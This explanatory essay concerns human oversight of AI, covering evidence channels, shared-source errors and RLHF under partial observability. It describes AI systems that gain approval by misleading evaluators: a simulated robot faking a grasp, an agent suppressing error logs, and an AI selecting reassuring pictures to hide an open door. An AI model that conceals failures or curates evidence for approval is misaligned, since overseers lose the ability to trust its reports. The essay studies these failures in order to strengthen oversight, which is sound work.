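# Independent Observation in Human Oversight of AI

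## What a human overseer may see that an AI does not

In human oversight of AI, a person supervises an AI system and can usually change what it does or what follows from its output. Hospitals, government departments and software companies rely on such oversight, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act require it for high-risk uses. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into monitoring the system and intervening when something looks wrong, and judges its success by whether harms become rarer and less severe. Both parts depend on what the person knows. Some overseers can examine for themselves what the AI is judging, but others see only its output and will probably miss an error that leaves the output looking normal.

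In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, describes an elderly woman who arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Euronews (2025) reported that the protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid at once. Hart examined her himself and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so the fluid could have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert. He refused, and a physician who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid. This is Hart's account; the hospital said it could not comment on a specific case.

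Since April 2026 the UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a critical briefing, points out that the tool writes new text and so can leave out facts that matter to the decision. If a summary omitted an applicant's account of an arrest, a caseworker who read only the summary would see no sign that anything was missing. In the pilot, technical specialists checked every summary before use and rejected 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to a government answer republished on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page (2026). According to a minister's answer of April 2026 on the same page, decision-makers must read all the evidence in the claim and not rely on the summary alone.

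### Terms

A few definitions make the difference between the nurse and the caseworker exact.

- An overseer is the person who monitors an AI system and can approve, correct or stop what it does. Hart was the overseer when he decided whether to act on the alert.
- Ground truth is the actual state of affairs that the AI's output is about. For the alert, it is whether the woman really had sepsis.
- An evidence channel is any route by which a fact reaches the overseer, such as eyesight, a sensor, a log or the AI's own message. Hart's view of the catheter was one channel and the flag on the screen was another.
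- An AI report is what the AI says about the world or about its own work, including summaries, labels and claims of completion. The summary of the asylum interview is an AI report.
- Independent access is an evidence channel whose content would still be right if the AI were mistaken or misreporting. The transcript gives the caseworker independent access to what the applicant said, because a bad summary does not alter it.
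- Private information is information about the outcome that the overseer has and the AI does not. The catheter was private information if the hospital's system had no record of the woman's dialysis.
- Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence. A caseworker shows it by leaving the transcript unopened because earlier summaries were good.

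Whether evidence is independent depends on the question. The transcript is independent evidence of what the applicant said in the interview, but it cannot establish whether the arrest took place.

An overseer can also have independent access without having private information, and Hart's case may be an example. Scientific American does not report whether the woman's kidney failure was already in her electronic record. If it was, the AI system may have had the decisive fact and used it poorly. Hart would still have had independent access, since he could see the catheter whatever the screen showed, but he would have had no information that the system lacked.

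### The broken leg

Psychologists were arguing about this kind of case long before modern AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a 1954 book comparing clinicians' forecasts with those of simple formulas, Paul Meehl imagined a sociologist with an equation for predicting whether a certain professor will go to the cinema on a given night. The equation gives a high probability (.90 in the book, .84 in Grove and Meehl's 1996 version), but the sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would now reject the equation's prediction. Grove and Meehl add that such cases can't be dismissed as rare, because there are many different kinds of rare fact, and together they may affect a sizeable share of predictions.

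Meehl's later work with colleagues suggests that people are too quick to see a broken leg, a reason to overrule the formula. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) repeats his earlier verdict that hardly half a dozen of some 90 investigations leaned even weakly towards the clinician, and puts the number of investigations by then at closer to 140. In the few experiments where people saw a formula's answer and could change it, they did worse than the formula alone.

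Grove and Meehl supply the arithmetic behind the reply. Take a yes-or-no prediction. Wherever the clinician and the formula agree, they are right equally often, so any difference between them must come from the cases in which the clinician overrules the formula. Let *d* be the share of all cases that the clinician overrules, and *q* the share of those overrulings that turn out right. In a yes-or-no disagreement exactly one side is right, which gives

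clinician's accuracy − formula's accuracy = *dq* − *d*(1 − *q*) = *d*(2*q* − 1).

The clinician does better than the formula only if *q*, the share of overrulings that are right, is above one half. In a hypothetical example, a formula is right in 700 of 1,000 cases and a clinician overrules it in 100. If 60 of the overrulings are right, the clinician gains 60 cases, loses 40 and finishes with 720. The comparative studies did not generally find such a gain, so clinicians' overrulings must typically have been wrong at least as often as right. Grove and Meehl think clinicians miss this because they remember errors by the formula that they could have prevented and forget the errors they would have added.

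Everybody is so sure about the broken leg because two things in that story are nearly certain. Anyone can verify a hip cast by looking at it, and everyone knows that a man in a hip cast stays at home. A parole board that sets aside a formula because a prisoner seems to have changed has neither certainty. The change is itself a doubtful inference, and it is only loosely linked to future behaviour. Hart's catheter is much closer to the hip cast. It was visible, and it is ordinary medical knowledge that giving too much fluid to a patient whose kidneys do not work is dangerous.

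### Different facts and different judgement

Grove and Meehl saw that the arithmetic, by counting all disagreements together, could hide the value of some overrulings. Some, the broken-leg calls, rest on a special fact. Others, perhaps most, arise because the clinician weighs the same facts differently from the formula, usually less well and inconsistently from case to case. Many bad reweighings could outweigh a few good broken-leg calls in the total, and if so, forbidding the broken-leg calls would make matters worse. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested this. They suggested that, if research confirmed it, clinicians should overrule the formula only on clear-cut facts and set a high threshold for doing so.

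A human overseer may have access to facts that a machine lacks, or may be better at judging facts that both have. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction for machine learning. Its example of "access to different information" is a doctor who can see a patient's physical condition, which is hard to encode for a model. It treats separately how humans and models process the information they receive. People have causal beliefs and can infer a lot from very few examples, but those beliefs also lead them to wrong conclusions, and a model will sometimes draw a sounder conclusion from patterns in a large dataset. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) discusses a model that includes the same two differences, under the name "information and capability asymmetry".

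At UC Davis Health in California, patients wore a chest sensor called the BioButton, which tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. Nurses heard that it could help to detect haemorrhagic strokes early. But Melissa Beebe, a nurse on the unit, told Scientific American that the early signs may be slurred speech, poor balance or difficulty in rousing the patient, and the device measured none of these. However well its software analysed the three signals, it lacked evidence that a nurse could get by talking to the patient. The hospital dropped the device after a pilot, saying that its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

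The AI also often has information that the overseer lacks. A tool at Stanford Medicine lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's records in a chat. One physician credited it with finding critical information buried in a cancer patient's file, which helped a team that included six pathologists reach a diagnosis. A person at the bedside has rarely read the whole record. Normally, an overseer probably has private information about one thing while the AI has far more information about everything else.

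Extra access does not always bring extra information. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of parole in Pennsylvania in which interviewers met the prisoners in person and also had their files. About a quarter of those released failed within a year. The interviewers' ratings predicted none of the outcomes, with a highest correlation of .06, while a model using only three facts from the file reached a modest .22. The follow-up covered only prisoners the board had released, so these figures may understate how well the interviewers judged whom to release, but Dawes and colleagues point out that no data support that defence.

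Some of the exceptions come from medicine. In one study that Dawes and colleagues cite, a critical-care doctor who had examined the patient and taken a history predicted outcomes better than a standard scoring system did. In another, doctors who saw the patients beat a formula for diagnosis. The doctors may have learned something from the examination that the formulas lacked, or they may have made better use of the data that both had. A later version of the scoring system predicted survival in intensive care better than such doctors did.

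Dawes and colleagues advised putting whatever clinicians believe to be important into the model and testing whether it predicts anything. An overseer's advantage in access to information lasts until someone gives the model the missing fact, for example by adding a field for dialysis, or until the model can infer it from other facts. An advantage in judgement is more fragile, since a better model can erase it without new inputs. When an overseer claims to know better than the AI, it is therefore worth asking which fact the AI did not have. "The catheter" is a good answer, and "experience" may be one if a track record supports it.

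### Knowing is one condition among four

An overseer who has the decisive fact may still fail to prevent harm. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that an effective overseer must meet:

- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects, for instance through a stop button that works;
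- epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what the risks are and which action would reduce them;
- self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it through, which a person may lose when watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles becomes so dull that the mind wanders;
- fitting intentions, a real wish to reduce the risk, which a racist overseer of university admissions would lack.

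Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much of each condition is enough depends on the setting. Independent observation is only one part of the second condition, epistemic access. Hart also had to know what a dialysis catheter implies and what else he could do for the patient. Explanations of the AI's output can improve epistemic access, as Sterz and colleagues suggest. However, an explanation that the AI produces is itself an AI report. It may expose bad reasoning, but it will lack any fact that never reached the system.

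In practice, it matters whether an overseer missed an error because they lacked the evidence or because they did not check it. Suppose again that the summary of an asylum interview omits an arrest. A caseworker who receives only the summary cannot see the omission, however diligent they are, and needs another source of evidence. If the caseworker can easily open the transcript but never does, they have failed to look. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias develops most easily with systems that work well, because it is then rational to spend one's attention elsewhere. A duty to read every transcript in full would also conflict with the purpose of the summaries, which the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) presents as a way to speed up work that takes decision-makers a substantial amount of time.

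A third caseworker might read the transcript and find the arrest but have no means of changing the decision. This caseworker lacks causal power. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for cases such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that disregards the overseer's actions by default. Gaube and colleagues warn that such an arrangement creates an illusion of control, because it gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. Hart was nearly in this position. He looked and saw the problem, but his objection counted for little until a physician took his side, so training him to be more vigilant would have changed nothing.

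How much overseers can find out for themselves varies widely with the work. In clinical decision support, software suggests a diagnosis or treatment from a scan or a record, and the clinician may also be able to examine the patient. A remote drone operator sees the scene only through the aircraft's sensors and a data link, and the AI may be using the same images. Software agents are AI systems that write and change code over many steps with little supervision. They return the work with a description of it, and a reviewer can read the description or run the tests.

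## Tracing what the overseer sees back to its source

An overseer's screen often puts sensor readings next to statements by the AI, in the same lettering and with nothing to tell them apart. Anyone who has to set up oversight, or judge whether it is real, can separate them by following each item back to where it came from. This takes four steps:

1. List the facts on which approval depends. Write each as a statement about the world that could turn out to be false, such as "the door is shut". "The dashboard is green" won't do, because it is about the system.
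2. List everything the overseer sees or hears about each fact.
3. Trace each item to its origin. Note which instrument or person produced it, which software handled it on the way, and how old it is.
4. Suppose that the fact is false and the AI has got it wrong. Would the item look any different? Then ask again, supposing that the AI knows the truth and misreports it.

An item gives the overseer independent access if the answer is yes both times. The question is worth asking twice because a mistaken AI may still pass on a reading that contradicts its claim, whereas an AI that misreports may change or withhold the reading.

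The items fall into four kinds:

- direct sight, when the overseer looks at the thing itself (hearing and touch count too);
- raw sensor data, when an instrument's reading reaches the overseer and the AI has no chance to alter, select or delay it;
- data processed or selected by the AI, when there is a real measurement behind the item but the AI has averaged, filtered, cropped or chosen it;
- AI reports, whatever they look like on the screen.

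Whether an overseer gets raw sensor data or data that the AI has handled depends on the route the data takes, not on the instrument. Anyone who reads a thermometer on the wall gets raw sensor data. If somebody connects that thermometer to the AI's dashboard for convenience, an overseer who reads the dashboard gets data that the AI has handled.

### A cold store

In an invented example, an AI runs a cold store full of frozen fish, controlling both the cooling and the door. Every hour, a night supervisor either approves leaving it to run or calls a technician. Approval depends on whether the air inside is below −15 °C, the door is shut, and the cooling machinery works.

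The supervisor's screen shows a temperature, a door status and a line of text written by the AI. A probe on the wall measures the temperature once a minute, and the AI displays the average of the last two hours of readings so that the number doesn't jump whenever someone fetches a pallet. The door status is a copy of the AI's last command to the door. A cheap battery thermometer also hangs among the pallets, and the supervisor can read it through a window.

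Now suppose the door jammed open half an hour ago, though the AI has ordered it to close. The air was at −20 °C and has warmed by 0.2 °C a minute since then, so it is now at −14 °C.

| What the supervisor sees | Where it comes from | Kind | Different if the AI is mistaken? | Different if the AI misreports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "−19.2 °C" | Wall probe, then the AI's two-hour average | Data processed by the AI | Yes, but late | Not reliably, since the AI produces the figure |
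| "Door: closed" | The AI's command to the door | AI report | No | No |
| "All normal" | Text the AI writes from the average and the command | AI report | No | No |
| −14 °C on the battery thermometer | Its own probe among the pallets | Raw sensor data | Yes | Yes |

Only the battery thermometer lets the supervisor check anything independently, and it measures only the temperature. The averaged figure is a real measurement, but it lags. The air reaches the −15 °C limit after 25 minutes, while the average reaches it after 77 minutes, when the air is already at about −4.6 °C. The display is therefore useless for the first hour, even though nobody has lied to the supervisor and the AI is doing what its designers intended.

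The door status is more deceptive because it looks like a sensor reading. "All normal" adds no evidence about the door, since the AI wrote that line from the two items above it. For the machinery, "all normal" is the only information the supervisor has. The overseer cannot check a fact if the table lists only AI reports for it, and the table's main use is to find such facts. The remedy for the door is easy. The supervisor can walk over and look, which would be direct sight, or the owner can fit a switch to the door frame and connect it to a lamp without going through the AI.

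### The light at Three Mile Island

In March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania relied on a light with the same defect as the cold store's door status. A relief valve in the reactor's cooling system opened correctly when the pressure rose but failed to close when the pressure fell, letting coolant escape. The light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators believed the valve was shut and did not heed indications to the contrary, and coolant kept escaping for more than two hours (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979).

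The light was added because the valve had also stuck open the year before. So the plant's staff already knew they needed to see whether the valve was open, but the light indicated something else.

The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, despite the stuck valve, if the operators had not interfered with the emergency system, which came on automatically and pumped in water. They feared that the cooling system was filling up completely and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They had learned to keep the water in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system, at a set level. But when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977, that level rose while the pressure fell. The operators there also interfered with the emergency pumping, apparently because they relied on the level. That reactor was running at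 only 9% of its power and was not seriously damaged, and neither the manufacturer nor the regulator told other plants what operators should do. A water gauge is independent of the command sent to a valve, but an overseer can still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Other evidence was hard to use. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel.

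The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later required "direct indication of relief and safety valve position (open or closed)" in the control room. The regulation applied to a handful of named projects with applications pending in February 1982, and its technically relevant requirements also applied to applicants under a newer licensing route. For plants already licensed to operate, the NRC's *Task IID Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements* records a similar demand in the action plan that followed the accident. The quoted wording predates the overhaul of reactor licensing that the NRC proposed in 2026.

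One way to meet such a rule is to measure the sound of flow through the valve. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position* describes tests in which engineers used sensors on six types of valve to measure the noise of steam flowing through them. The signal was 100 to 1,000 times greater when the valve was open than when it was shut. A sensor like this responds to the steam, regardless of what command the control system has sent.

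In *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System* (2004), the BWR Owners' Group, which represents operators of boiling-water reactors, told the NRC that it expected no safety benefit from separate indicators in those plants. The group was requesting a change that would save its members money, but its argument still raises the fair question of whether approval really depends on each fact listed in step one. If a fact changes no decision, an independent channel for it adds expense and gives the overseer one more thing to watch.

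### The Royal Majesty

The cold store's thermometer helps because it has its own probe. A cross-check can look just as good without having a separate source, as happened on the cruise ship Royal Majesty. In June 1995, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

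In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, explained the error. Within about an hour of departure, the cable to the satellite antenna had come loose, and the GPS receiver fell back on dead reckoning, which estimates position from a known starting point and the ship's speed and heading. This method misses any sideways push from wind or current. An east-northeasterly wind and the sea slowly carried the ship off its track, and the crew did not notice for more than a day.

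The receiver did give a warning, chirping for a second and showing "SOL" and "DR" on its small display. But the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995) points out that the receiver was on a chart table behind a wall, about 15 feet from the navigation console. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not check the mark.

The autopilot had its own cross-check. It calculated a second position by dead reckoning and would sound a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. The officers had known this alarm to go off when the satellite signal was poor. But once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations took their heading and speed from the same instruments, so they gave virtually the same wrong position and the alarm stayed silent. This is a shared-source error, one that misleads both an AI and its overseer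 because they rely on the same sensor, record or model. The autopilot was not an AI in the modern sense, but the fault would be the same if it had been.

The officers' manual checks had the same weakness. They plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, as the master required, but took the coordinates from the GPS. When the master visited the bridge, he looked at the chart and at the map on the radar display. Both showed the ship on its track because both used the GPS position.

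He also asked whether his officers had seen the buoys that mark the shipping lane. The second officer said he had seen one, but he had not. He later testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", so the master was getting the GPS position again, reported as a sighting. Earlier, the chief officer had taken a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the lane because it appeared about when and where he expected it. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck some 17 miles to the west. The radar was independent of the GPS, but the chief officer relied on the GPS to decide what the echo was.

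There was plenty of evidence that did not come from the GPS:

- Loran-C, a radio navigation system based on land stations, showed the correct position when the crew looked at it after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to square with an error that must have been many miles by then, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.
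- The depth alarm was still at its harbour setting of 0 metres. At the usual 3 metres it would have gone off before the grounding, possibly 40 minutes before.
- The one radar in use was on its 6-mile range. On the 12-mile range it would have shown Nantucket.
- Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and finally blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing.

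The NTSB wrote that the officers were, "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display". It suggested that, because the GPS had been reliable for more than three years, they may have stopped believing that they needed two independent sources.

Tracing each item to its source would have exposed the problems with the alarm and the chart before the ship sailed. The NTSB similarly said that a systematic engineering analysis of how each part of the bridge system could fail would likely have revealed the sequence. But the second officer also had independent access through the lookouts and did not act on what they told him, and a table would not have changed that.

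### How a cross-check fails in the cold store

Suppose the owner of the cold store now wants more checks on the AI and adds a second temperature display in the office, connected directly to the wall probe. The display would show warming at once because it doesn't use the AI's two-hour average. But it relies on the same probe as the AI, so if the probe sticks at −20 °C, both will be wrong and they will agree. To find this shared dependence, the person doing the tracing has to go all the way back to the probe, and will then also see that three displays connected to it are a single piece of evidence.

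A record can be independent of the AI but too old to help. Suppose the owner replaces the battery thermometer with a radio model that sends readings to the supervisor's phone. If its battery dies at two in the morning, the phone keeps showing the last reading, −20.1 °C. The AI had no part in producing that number, but it fails the test in step four because nothing that happens after two o'clock can change it. At Three Mile Island, the printer that logged alarms ran more than an hour behind events and jammed at one point.

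The simplest protection is to show when each reading was taken and to blank old readings. After the Royal Majesty ran aground, its owner fitted a GPS receiver that sends no position when it loses the satellite signal. According to the NTSB, the missing position should set off the autopilot's alarm immediately.

The owner might also have a second AI model review the first one's log every hour. If that log contains only the averaged temperature and the door command, the second model will probably report no problem, because it has the same inputs as the first. Giving it the raw probe readings would help. But if the two models come from the same family and had similar training, both may misclassify a slow rise in temperature as routine defrosting. A second model may still catch some errors, but until someone measures how often both are wrong at the same time, their agreement should be given little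 weight.

### Selecting true evidence

An AI can mislead an overseer without showing them anything false. Suppose a camera photographs the door of a cold store every five minutes, taking 144 pictures in a 12-hour night. In the morning the supervisor must decide whether the fish stored there can go out for delivery, and the AI attaches six of the pictures to its report. One night the door stood open for 50 minutes, so ten of the pictures show it open, but all six in the report show it shut.

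Every picture is genuine, and the supervisor may well feel that they have seen the door for themselves, but they have seen only the pictures the AI selected. The AI may not be trying to deceive anyone. Warm, damp air from outside could fog the lens while the door is open, and an AI that leaves out blurred pictures would then leave out the ones taken when the door was open. An AI that wanted to hide the open door could produce the same report.

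So the trace has to cover the selection as well as the pictures. It helps to ask who chose these six and what would have happened to a picture that showed something wrong. Random selection outside the AI's control would remove the bias, but six random pictures would still miss the open door about 64% of the time. It would be better if the supervisor could open any picture from the night, starting with the times when an independent thermometer showed warming. If 144 pictures are too many, the supervisor could check the door with less work by using a switch that records every opening.

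### Transparency, explanation and accuracy

When asked about independent evidence, people who sell or defend an AI system may instead describe another of its virtues, such as transparency. Transparency is necessary for tracing, since nobody can trace an item through software they know nothing about, but it does not replace independent evidence. The cold store's owner could publish the averaging formula and label the door status "close command sent". Both changes would be improvements, but the supervisor would still not know whether the door was shut. Similarly, an accurate label on the light at Three Mile Island might have made the operators more suspicious, but they would still have needed evidence from the valve.

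An AI's explanation is still an AI report, but it can help the supervisor decide where to look. If the AI writes that the store is cold because the door closed at 01:40, the supervisor can check that claim by looking at the door.

Accuracy is the easiest to confuse with independence, because a more accurate instrument sounds like a better check. Suppose that in 1,000 hourly checks, the AI's reading is wrong about which side of the limit the temperature is on once, and the battery thermometer's is wrong 20 times. A second screen that copies the AI's figure would be right 999 times, but wrong the one time the supervisor needed it. The thermometer is much less accurate, but if its errors are unrelated to the AI's, it has a 98% chance of being right that time.

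The thermometer's errors still matter. The thermometer and the AI would disagree about 21 times in the 1,000 checks, and the AI would be right in about 20 of them. A supervisor who overruled the AI every time would be right in only about one of those 21 cases, far below the one half that Grove and Meehl's arithmetic requires. When the thermometer disagrees with the screen, the supervisor should go and look at the door before deciding anything.

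## Checking whether a partial view rewards the wrong behaviour

The AI in the cold store might leave out the pictures of the open door by accident. But if its developers train it on the supervisor's approval, they may teach it to leave them out every night, because reports without those pictures get better ratings. OpenAI ran into a similar problem in 2017.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a training method developed jointly with DeepMind's safety team. A person watches two short video clips of an AI's behaviour and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. The AI uses these choices to build a model of what the person wants, then practises to score well on that model. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. In another task, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to put its hand between the camera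 and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

On a flat video, a hand around the object looked the same as a hand in front of it. This is partial observability, where different states of the world look the same to the person judging them. Hovering in front of the object earned the same approval as grasping it and was presumably easier. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the robot meant to deceive anyone. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge.

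The method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and companies have used versions of it to train ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

### Apparent return and true return

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what such training selects when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. Their model has these parts:

- A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, and a piece of work is a sequence of states, *s*.
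- The true return G(*s*) adds up the rewards of all the states in the sequence. It measures how good the work really was by the evaluator's own standards.
- The observation O(*s*) is what the evaluator sees. Several sequences can produce the same observation.
- The belief B(*s′* | O(*s*)) is the probability that the evaluator gives to each possible sequence *s′* after seeing the observation.
- The apparent return G_obs(*s*) is the average of the true return over that belief: G_obs(*s*) = Σ B(*s′* | O(*s*)) G(*s′*), summed over all *s′*.

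The evaluator compares two pieces of work and usually prefers the one with the higher apparent return. The probability of preferring *a* to *b* is 1/(1 + e^(−β(G_obs(*a*) − G_obs(*b*)))), where G_obs is the apparent return and a larger β means more consistent choices. Unlike the evaluator, the AI sees the full state.

A policy, π, is the AI's rule for choosing actions. Its average true return is J(π), and its average apparent return is J_obs(π). Standard RLHF assumes the evaluator saw everything, so even with unlimited comparisons it learns the apparent return, G_obs, instead of the true return, G, and it picks the policy with the highest J_obs.

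The evaluator can err in two directions. The overestimation error E⁺ is G_obs − G when the work looks better than it is, and zero otherwise. The underestimation error E⁻ is G − G_obs when the work looks worse than it is, and zero otherwise. Write Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) for their averages under a policy. Lang and colleagues then define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to some reference policy:

- deceptive inflation, when a policy has a higher Ē⁺ than the reference and also a higher J_obs, so that it gains approval while making the evaluator overestimate more;
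- overjustification, when a policy has a lower Ē⁻ than the reference but also a lower J, so that it corrects an unfavourable impression at the expense of the work.

Neither definition includes intention. The paper's example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going through last week's work in detail. The adviser learns more about that work, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

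Theorem 4.5, the central result, assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning that the same state always looks the same. Let π_true be a policy with the highest possible J, and π_obs one with the highest possible J_obs. Suppose that π_true is not among the best-looking policies and π_obs is not among the truly best. Then

Ē⁺(π_obs) > Ē⁺(π_true), or Ē⁻(π_obs) < Ē⁻(π_true), or both.

In words, if training on appearances picks a worse policy than it should, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

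The proof is short. For any single piece of work, E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G, because one of the two errors is always zero. Averaging over a policy gives

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Replacing π_true with π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side grows. The left-hand side must grow too, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. If overestimation rises, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because it also looks better. If underestimation falls, it meets the definition of overjustification, because it is also actually worse.

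The theorem gives no estimate of how often training goes wrong. It also leaves out the AI's own messages, because observations in the model depend only on the state of the world. Lang and colleagues mention an AI that manages someone's assets and tells them the value is rising when it is not. An AI that can write such reports has an extra way to influence what the evaluator believes, so the real problem may well be worse than the modelled one.

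### A log that hides failures

An example in the paper's appendix shows where the incentive comes from. A software agent has to install graphics drivers and then decide whether to try installing CUDA, a package that needs those drivers. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the drivers is worth 1, a working copy of CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5. The agent can also add code that suppresses error messages. Hiding a failure this way subtracts a further *r*, because the evaluator dislikes concealment. A successful installation appears in the log with or without this code.

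The total return is therefore 1 if the agent stops after the drivers, 11 if CUDA works, −4 if CUDA fails visibly, and −4 − *r* if it fails and the agent hides the failure.

Suppose the log confirms the drivers and contains nothing about CUDA. Either the agent stopped, or it tried, failed and suppressed the error. Let *h* be the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure. The silent log then appears to be worth

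(1 − *h*) × 1 + *h* × (−4 − *r*) = 1 − *h*(5 + *r*).

A visible failure is worth −4 and looks like it. Suppressing errors makes a difference only when the installation fails, so it gains approval exactly when 1 − *h*(5 + *r*) > −4, which means

*h* < 5/(5 + *r*).

With *r* = 1, the threshold is 5/6, so training would stop rewarding concealment only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a silent log hid a failure. If concealment is much worse than failure, say *r* = 20, the threshold falls to 20%.

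The table gives the average returns when the installation works half the time, *h* is also one half, and *r* = 1.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True return, J | Apparent return, J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and suppresses errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training picks the policy in the last row, which the evaluator overestimates by 1.5 on average. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents with different values of *h* and *r*, the agents switched from hiding to honest logging at exactly the values the formula predicts.

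More suspicion would help here, but it can also do harm. Suppose that CUDA has only a 10% chance of working and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1. But stopping produces a silent log, which the evaluator values at −4.4. The evaluator correctly values an attempt with honest logging at −2.5, so training favours the attempt. This is overjustification, because the agent makes an attempt that will probably fail in order to show that it isn't hiding anything.

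When CUDA's chance of success is above zero but below one third, stopping is truly best, but no level of suspicion leads training to select it. This is because stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while a concealed attempt produces it only on failure and otherwise produces a visible success.

The paper's other example leads to needless logging. The agent has installed the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a mathematics library for it. The thresholds in the appendix correspond to a value of 5 for success and −1 for failure. Default settings log only errors, so an empty log means either that NumPy works or that the agent never tried to install it. A verbose setting also logs success, but the evaluator dislikes the clutter, which lowers the value by *r*.

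Let *t* be the evaluator's belief that silence means success, and *p* the chance that the installation works. Doing nothing appears to be worth 5*t*, and a default installation 5*tp* − (1 − *p*), which is always less because the installation can produce a visible error. Training therefore never selects the default installation, even when it is actually the best option. It selects the verbose one if *p*(6 − *r*) − 1 is greater than 5*t*, and doing nothing otherwise.

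With *p* = 0.5 and *r* = 1, the agent switches between verbose logging and skipping the NumPy installation at *t* = 0.3. It produces long, unwanted logs if the evaluator is distrustful, and skips the installation if the evaluator is trusting, benefiting from the evaluator's assumption that NumPy was installed. The simulated agents mostly behaved as predicted, but in four settings they used verbose logging when the theory predicted that they would skip the installation.

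### Applying the test to an approval process

The same comparison works outside software. Let *F* be the value of a failure that the AI reports, *N* the value of the innocent explanation for silence, and *H* the value of a hidden failure, with *H* the lowest of the three. Hiding a failure earns more approval than reporting it whenever the probability that the approver assigns to a hidden failure is below (*N* − *F*)/(*N* − *H*).

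Suppose the owner of the cold store trains the AI on the supervisor's ratings of its morning report. A quiet night has a value of 0. An open door has a value of −10 if the AI reports it, since someone has to test the fish, and −60 if the AI conceals it, since spoiled fish goes out for delivery. The threshold is 10/60, or about 17%. If the door stands open one night in 50, a sensible supervisor who sees six pictures of a shut door will put the chance of a hidden opening at 2% at most. That is below the threshold, so training will reward the AI for leaving out the pictures of the open door.

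Even without numbers, the owner can show the supervisor two reports, one that honestly describes an open door and one with six reassuring pictures, and see which the supervisor rates higher. If it's the reassuring one, the owner should change what the supervisor sees before using the ratings for training. The owner should do the same before using approval ratings to choose between two finished AI products, because any selection based on appearances favours a high J_obs.

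Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs = J if the evaluator knows exactly which policy the AI follows and reasons perfectly about its consequences. Such an evaluator would not be fooled on average, because they could work out the policy's expected return without observing anything.

The cold store shows that this condition is very demanding. Suppose the AI always hides an open door. Then the supervisor's 2% is exactly right, and a silent report gets an average rating of −1.2, which matches the truth. But an honest report of an open door would still get −10, so a supervisor who compares single reports prefers the silent one. To reward honesty, the supervisor would have to compare whole policies, at −1.2 for always concealing and −0.2 for always reporting, and know which policy had produced each report. Random audits could at least show how often a silent report leaves something out.

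Evaluators also cannot always solve the problem by choosing differently. In another example from the paper, the best action usually looks the same as an inferior action *b* but occasionally ends up as a different inferior action *a*. The AI chooses *b* if the evaluator favours the appearance that *b* shares with the best action, because *b* produces that appearance every time, and it chooses *a* if the evaluator favours the appearance of *a*. No pattern of preferences makes the AI choose the best action, because the evaluator cannot see how that action differs from *b*.

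### Building the limited view into training

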